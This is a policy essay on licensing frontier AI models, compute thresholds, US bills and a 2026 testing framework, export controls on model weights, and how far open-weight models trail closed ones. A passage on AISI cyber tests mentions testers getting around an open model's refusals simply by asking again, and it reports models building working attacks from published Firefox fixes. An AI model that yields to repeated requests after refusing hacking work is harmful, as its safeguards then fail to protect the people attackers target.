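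The second premise supports only part of the conclusion. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, a regulator has little basis for refusing a training license on the grounds that the model will be dangerous. The regulator can still check whether the developer has secured its data center, plans to test the model during training, and has agreed to stop if the results are bad, so a training license would depend mostly on these precautions. A deployment license can take the finished model's abilities into account.

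*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a process that takes this into account, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would first need authorization to train a model above a compute threshold, based partly on its estimates of how the model's abilities would develop. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a certificate that set conditions for its use. The requirements could change as the regulator and developer learned what the model could do.

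The third premise is strongest for open-weight models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The government could therefore allow release first and keep the power to reverse it, provided the harm is not sudden and nobody steals the weights.

Even if all three premises are true, licensing helps only if the regulator makes better decisions than the developer would make under reporting rules and liability. Most objections are to that assumption.

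### Immature tests and small agencies

Smith, who favored licensing, wrote that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy". Developers kept finding new abilities and safety problems in their models after release. A regulator that relied on such evaluations could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it, or hold up a harmless one. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges, two of which concern evaluation: writing requirements that are specific but complete, and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

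One could reply that other licensing systems also started with weak science. The same work describes an American company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine it had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug, but gave officials only 60 days to object. It waited until 1962 to extend this to 180 days and to require clinical trials that also showed whether the drug worked.

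This shows that a regulator can begin without perfect tests. But a basic toxicity test would have caught the problem in 1937, and there may be no equally simple test for the most serious AI risks. Egan and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where it is much easier to see how a machine fails. Smith would therefore require developers to follow a rigorous testing process, fix the problems they find and keep monitoring the model after release. This is a reasonable way to use imperfect tests, though it gives the regulator less reason to be confident that an approved model is safe.

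Staffing is the other problem. Egan and colleagues found that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, received only $10 million to $20 million in fiscal year 2025. The top salary in the relevant part of NIST's budget was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for work on its evaluation team. Egan and colleagues recommended $59.2 million a year for CAISI to cover testing and advice, but not licensing decisions.

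Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator would not need a huge staff, and Congress can afford to pay that staff well. But Congress has often chosen to underfund such offices. An understaffed agency might approve whatever companies submit or keep them waiting for months.

Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths. Egan and colleagues use nuclear power as a warning. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States stopped approving new reactors for more than 30 years. They estimate that producing a year's worth of the world's energy from coal alone would cause 4.4 million deaths from accidents and pollution, compared with 5,300 for nuclear power. They conclude that AI needs credible safeguards, since a serious accident could lead to a similar backlash. The same figures also illustrate the harm regulators can do by blocking a technology that is safer than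 the alternative.

### Incumbents and open research

Licensing may protect large companies from competition, because they can pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand a few months' delay more easily than their challengers can. They also employ many of the experts who would help write the standards. Toner and Fist warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. OpenAI's open call for licensing powerful models in 2023, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls, did not ease such fears.

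A compute threshold exempts university groups and startups with ordinary budgets. But the companies most likely to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can almost afford a frontier training run, and they would need a license as soon as they became serious competitors. Fist and colleagues wanted to raise the threshold over time partly for this reason.

Scharre argues that the industry is heading toward an oligopoly anyway, because training costs so much, and proposes public computing power as a remedy. The US government had begun a pilot program that gives academics and small businesses access to cloud computing, and Scharre suggests an international version modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that 23 nations share. Public computing power could help researchers a great deal, but it would do less for a startup that wants to sell its own frontier model, unless the government provided tens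 of thousands of chips.

A deployment license would also affect researchers who use open-weight models to study how models work, adapt them to other languages or run them without sending private data to a company. Scharre acknowledges that open models are good for science and competition, but anyone with the weights can quickly strip out the safeguards. Under the plan, trusted researchers could use powerful models through the national cloud. This would give them access to models they cannot train themselves, but officials would decide whom to trust.

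Fist and colleagues' rule of comparing a model with what is already available could limit the damage. If a developer wanted to publish the weights of a model no more capable than several that people could already download, the regulator should find little added risk. The decision would be harder for open-weight models that are clearly better than any before them.

### Legal limits

A president probably cannot create a licensing system without Congress. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the Trump administration had no authority to make developers submit frontier models for vetting, though it could use existing agencies to offer voluntary tests. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Deciding which AI models a company may sell could well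 be such a decision. Fist and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Congress for a new law.

That law would have to be clear about who can change the compute threshold. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a regulator that moved the threshold without explicit authority could lose in court. Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. Egan and colleagues estimate that it takes two to three years from proposal to final rule, and algorithmic efficiency would improve 7- to 20-fold in that time at Scharre's rate. Congress could set shorter procedures for changing the threshold, but courts would still expect the regulator to explain its choice.

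Requiring a license to publish model weights could conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require permission before someone may speak or publish. In the 1990s the government required export licenses for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on publishing source code, though the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

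The First Amendment may not protect model weights as it does source code, because people cannot read billions of numbers the way they read code. Even if it does, a grave enough danger might justify restrictions. A license to train looks legally safer than a license to publish, since running 58,000 chips is more an industrial activity than a form of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and allow prompt court review. Lawmakers who want a deployment license to survive a court challenge should include similar protections.

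### Fist's two positions in 2023

Three months after the CNAS comment, Fist and Toner listed both licenses to train frontier models and rules about which safeguards a model needs before deployment among the measures that would be hard to implement "at present". Their doubts therefore applied to both the training and deployment parts of the July plan. They had put reporting first for the same reasons, which overlap with the objections above.

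The difference is mostly one of sequence. The July comment treated the standards for a license as work still to be done. The October article did not reject licenses, and it expressed hope that a registry would give the government the knowledge and staff for stricter rules later. Someone could consistently want a registry first and a licensing agency eventually.

But the two texts suggest different laws. The first asks Congress for a regulator with authority to enforce standards, while the second leaves stricter rules for the future, "if warranted". If Congress included a licensing power in the first law, the regulator could start using it once the tests were good enough, and Congress would not have to pass a second law, possibly during an emergency. However, an agency that already has the power may use it too early. Fist had different co-authors on the two texts, and the second drew on workshops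 that included skeptics of regulation, so the change in emphasis may not be entirely Fist's own.

### CNAS's position in 2025

None of the nine main recommendations in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* calls for licenses or a compute threshold. Egan and colleagues want a stronger CAISI, protection for whistleblowers, better coordination between agencies, and plans for responding to AI incidents. They warn against "blunt, ill-targeted, or burdensome regulation" and present the European Union's rules as an example of regulation that holds back innovation. They describe growth in compute as a trend that has accompanied rising capabilities and risks, but they don't use it to trigger legal duties.

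One recommendation, close to the older plan, is for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to prepare a scheme for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. Under the scheme, developers could not deploy models with dangerous dual-use capabilities until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. This would work much like a deployment license, but it would depend on a model's capabilities, and the government would not use it until there was evidence that it was needed.

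Caleb Withers worked on both this report and the 2023 comment. Scharre gave feedback on drafts but may not have agreed with every recommendation. The authors may have become more doubtful about licensing, or may have chosen proposals that the Trump administration could accept, since much of the report explains how to carry out the administration's AI plan. CNAS researchers do not appear to have revived the licensing proposal in 2026.

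### A veto instead of a license

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill, S. 5616, that resembled the CNAS plan more closely. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It would have covered a model that met three conditions:

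- The developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.
- It was a general-purpose model, or one designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities.
- Users in the United States had access to it.

The second condition barely narrows the threshold, because almost every model of that size is general-purpose. The third condition is awkward because the office was supposed to review models before anyone outside the company had access to them. Presumably the senators meant models that developers planned to offer to Americans.

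A developer could have trained a model without permission, but would have had to follow standards for cybersecurity and for testing how people might misuse the model. Before release, it would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office, comparing what a person could do with and without the model, and send the office the results. The office could then have started a review of up to 90 days and forbidden the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks.

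This is a veto rather than a license, because the developer could go ahead if the review office did nothing, whereas under licensing the developer has to wait for the agency to act. The bill itself did not require developers to wait for a review to finish, although the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

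The bill addressed several of the objections to licensing. The office would have had to explain a refusal, and the developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay. But the bill authorized only $50 million, about what Anthropic now spends on computing in half a day. The bill expired two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended.

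A 2025 bill would have placed stricter requirements on developers. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it also used a compute threshold and would have barred them from deploying a model, including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation program. They would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

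### The August 2026 framework

In early August 2026 the Trump administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. This is the closest the federal government has come to licensing them, although Trump had promised fewer rules. His June executive order required the framework but disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The argument depends on events that summer. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model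 broadly. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group ARI, also describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme.

The description overstates the legal position, because OpenAI did not need a license and chose to cooperate. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products has good reason to agree to such a request. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that the government can suspend a flagship model with little warning until Congress acts. Two cases are not enough to show what would happen to a company that refused, especially since Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

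The administration has not published the framework, so nobody outside the process can check which models it covers. CBS News reported in September that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed its coverage as unknown. The trigger seems to be a model's capabilities rather than its training compute, since the June order set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Such a trigger could cover a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations, but a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will qualify.

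The secrecy also removes most of the protections that a formal license could offer. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October one, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. A licensing agency could abuse its power too, but published criteria, written reasons and court appeals would make abuse easier to detect and correct. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with disclosure and judicial review.

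### The bills of 2026

The leading companies no longer agree on how much power the government should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares that power under the federal rules that OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed in June 2026. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan, which is based on the FAA, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

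The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license the outside organizations that check developers, but not the models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the bill as mainly a way to give the government more information, with an emergency power added. The bill's duties start at 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold by rule. Trahan has since revised the bill.

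Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) had called for independent monitors inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act is the closest of these bills to the deployment license that Fist and colleagues proposed.

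| Plan | What triggers it | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues, 2023 | Training compute, with a suggested threshold of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Deployment and, ideally, training |
| Scharre, 2024 | Large numbers of advanced chips, and training of the most capable models | Access to chips |
| S. 5616, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, plus conditions on the model's purpose and users | Deployment, through a veto |
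| Bill described by Biometric Update, 2025 | A compute threshold | Deployment, if the developer does not comply |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Unpublished; apparently capabilities | Formally nothing, but in practice perhaps the timing of a release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | More than 10^26 operations | Outside verifiers, with an emergency power over developers |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Deployment |

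The bills with compute thresholds would make it hard to adjust those thresholds as algorithms improve. S. 5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do, but Congress would have had to pass them. Under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let an official change the threshold alone, but only to raise it. That would spare more developers as training runs grow, but it would not help the government cover dangerous models that take less compute to train.

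A compute threshold that misses capable models is a more serious problem for an approval requirement than for reporting. A developer just above the threshold might wait months for permission, while a competitor just below it could release an equally capable model at once. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, so they would not have needed approval under a threshold at that level. Such a rule would also give every developer a strong reason to find ways to train dangerous capabilities with less compute.

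## Controls on trained models

A training license or a limit on chips restricts who can build a powerful model, but doesn't stop people from using one that somebody else has built if they can get a copy. In March 2024, Scharre wrote that limits on compute would "slow, but not halt" the spread of AI capabilities, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a developer needs. He expected the limits to work better if the government also controlled trained models, for example by restricting the export of certain ones.

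Scharre's main example was China. Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. But a Chinese laboratory needs those chips less if it can download a large model from the internet and remove the safeguards. One "uncensored" version of Llama 2 took 19 hours to train. In the TIME essay that September, Scharre extended the idea to the whole chain of production, from the machines that make chips to the finished model.

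### Fewer leaders, wider access

According to Scharre, rising training costs are pushing frontier research toward an oligopoly, but the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, so someone willing to publish the weights can eventually afford to train an equivalent. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer released openly, cost $600,000 to train.

It takes only one developer to make a model public. If each company able to train a certain model has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three companies and 88 percent with 20.

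In Scharre's three examples, an open equivalent appeared 35 months after AlphaFold, 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since AlphaFold is a very different kind of model from the other two.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how access to AI capabilities can widen while the leading developers stay ahead. More efficient training lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. A company that still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a more accurate one.

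At Scharre's rates, the cost of matching a new capability halves every 6.3 months. If the capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, a company with $10 million could afford to match it after 42 months, and a group with $100,000 after 84. But a leader that keeps spending $1 billion per model would have 100 times as much effective compute after 42 months and 10,000 times as much after 84.

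Large developers will therefore usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and that governments should prepare before others catch up.

They also note that leaders can extend their advantage by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret. Smaller developers can catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in recognizing handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. If a leader publishes its weights, or a spy steals them, others get the capability immediately. Model controls are meant to prevent this.

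### Developers without new chips

Scharre estimates that developers limited to chips from 2020 would trail the frontier by two to three years if they still had access to better algorithms. By 2027, their old chips would make training about ten times as expensive, but algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, which would offset that tenfold increase in 28 months.

The handicap grows as everyone else's chips improve, so the delay grows too. At Scharre's rates, the delay is a third of the time since 2020, which is two years for a 2026 frontier model and three years for a 2029 one. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues later estimated, overcoming the tenfold handicap takes only about 15 months.

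Chinese laboratories have stayed much closer than that. The estimate assumes perfectly enforced export controls, so this does not refute it, and Scharre listed several gaps in the actual controls. Nvidia had sold Chinese firms about 100,000 chips designed to comply with the original rules, smugglers were bringing in others, and Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad.

### How far open-weight models trail

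Epoch AI uses its capability index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. It averaged six months on a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

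These figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, which the index leaves out.

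In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills directly, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks for the models to attack. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a Claude model four months older. In the 32-step simulation, it got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older.

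| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Hacking, AISI | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
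| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings. The lag has stayed between three and ten months, so Scharre's figure of seven months for GPT-3.5 was a good guide to later lags.

The gap between open and closed models could still widen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts one of those closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about seven months ahead of the trend.

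The open models were also cheap to run and had few working safeguards. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused some of the short tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

The bigger problem for a control based on compute is how little compute it takes to train these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained the open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148 on the index in early 2026. Grok 4 had scored 147 half a year earlier, with 86 times as much compute. Grok 4 may be an extreme case, but GPT-5 scored only 150 with about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, by an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative. Leading open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in late 2025 took between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. An export control that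 started at 10^26 FLOP would miss all of these open models, even if American companies had made them.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration adopted almost exactly the control Scharre had suggested. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added certain AI model weights to the list of items that need an export license. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first American export controls on model weights.

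The rule applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally have refused a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the exceptions. Companies could generally send weights to users in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

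That last exemption would have released more closed models from control as open models improved, without anyone having to amend the threshold. Stopping a company from exporting a model achieves little when its foreign customer can download a better one.

But the rule did not control open-weight models, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms, so the main route that worried Scharre stayed open. An American company would have needed a license to send a large model's weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military. Morrison Foerster attributes the exemption to the smaller size of open models at the time.

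The rule was still useful against theft and diversion because it would have discouraged companies from storing their most valuable weights in poorly protected data centers abroad, where a rival government might obtain them. However, it would have covered only a few models. Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, came out soon after the rule, and according to Kaplan's December 2026 disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year would have fallen below it.

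Nobody had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the requirements were due to start, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The episode therefore provides evidence about how to design such a control, but not about how well one works.

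### The order of June 2026

Thirteen months later, on June 12, 2026, the same administration's Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person". The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company decided it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on June 30. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) gives the fullest account of the restriction.

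In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why a control on foreigners became a general ban. A company can hardly check the nationality of every user of a popular program overnight, and some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals.

The reason for the order is disputed. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Froman mentions two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, or that the order was part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

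The legal basis is also uncertain. The government relied on export law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends a question to a model on an American server never receives the model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no law gave the government this power.

The June order is a poor test of Scharre's proposal because it named two models already in use, set no threshold and restricted access to a service. With an export control on models above a compute threshold, developers would know in advance which models were covered, and the control could apply only to the weights. Congress or the department could write a much narrower rule than the June order.

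The shutdown does support one part of the argument for model controls. The government could stop people from using Fable 5 because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, the same letter would have had almost no effect, so any control on an open model has to come before its release.

Hosted models also allow milder measures than a shutdown. Rasser would have the government require a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw, and tighter limits on access and more detailed logs for a moderate risk. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, which would lapse unless independent experts confirmed the danger.

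The government has done little about open models. Its voluntary review of frontier models, completed in August, excludes them, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials had told AI companies they were considering adding open models to the review.

### Open research, foreign models and secrecy

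Restricting the release of weights would remove some benefits. AISI, which worries about misuse, notes that users can rely on an open model not to change, and that some of its safety research requires access to weights. An August letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership depends on a strong, open ecosystem that spreads AI through every sector of the economy. Scharre recognizes the conflict between wide access and preventing misuse but says his report does not try to resolve it.

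The January 2025 rule avoided most of this objection by exempting open weights, but the exemption also made it much less effective. A narrower alternative would restrict only open models clearly more capable than any already available. Researchers would keep the open models they have now but wait longer for more capable ones.

American restrictions also leave foreign developers free to publish. The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from China, so a ban on American releases might barely delay the spread of a capability. Such restrictions could also drive customers away. Froman writes that people outside the United States must choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones that are somewhat behind. Rasser expects each unpredictable shutdown to push developers and governments toward Chinese products, which are often cheaper.

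Model controls now depend on compute limits at least as much as compute limits depend on model controls. Scharre wanted model controls because limits on chips could not stop Chinese laboratories from downloading American models. But when the open models are Chinese, the United States can influence their release mainly by limiting the chips used to train the next ones, or through an agreement with China.

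Another drawback is slower progress. Scharre notes that export controls on models could make algorithmic improvements less widely available. That would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would also deprive universities and startups of methods that make ordinary models cheaper.

It is unclear how much an export control would add to existing secrecy. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. They expect methods to spread mainly through employees who change jobs, which a control on weights would not prevent.

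### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Even if a capability will eventually spread, governments can use the time before it does to make it less dangerous. Scharre briefly mentions that society might "harden itself" against the dangers. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time for network defenders to prepare.

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government encourage or, where it has the authority, require audits of the most capable closed models, because their abilities are a good indication of what open models will do later. If testers find that a closed model can break into a common type of software, defenders can use that model to find and fix the flaws before an open equivalent appears. Large developers can also run many more copies of a model than an attacker with a small budget.

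Four to seven months is enough time to fix a web browser, but probably not enough to replace old equipment in hospitals or power plants. Even browsers are vulnerable between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for Firefox to locate flaws and build working attacks in that interval, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the interval, which would help against attackers using any model.

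Monitoring data centers will not reveal most of these attackers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less.

Defense may be much harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-structure prediction model might not yield a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. They want governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of such attacker-favoring capabilities early. A compute threshold is unlikely to be enough, since AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a millionth of the January 2025 rule's threshold.
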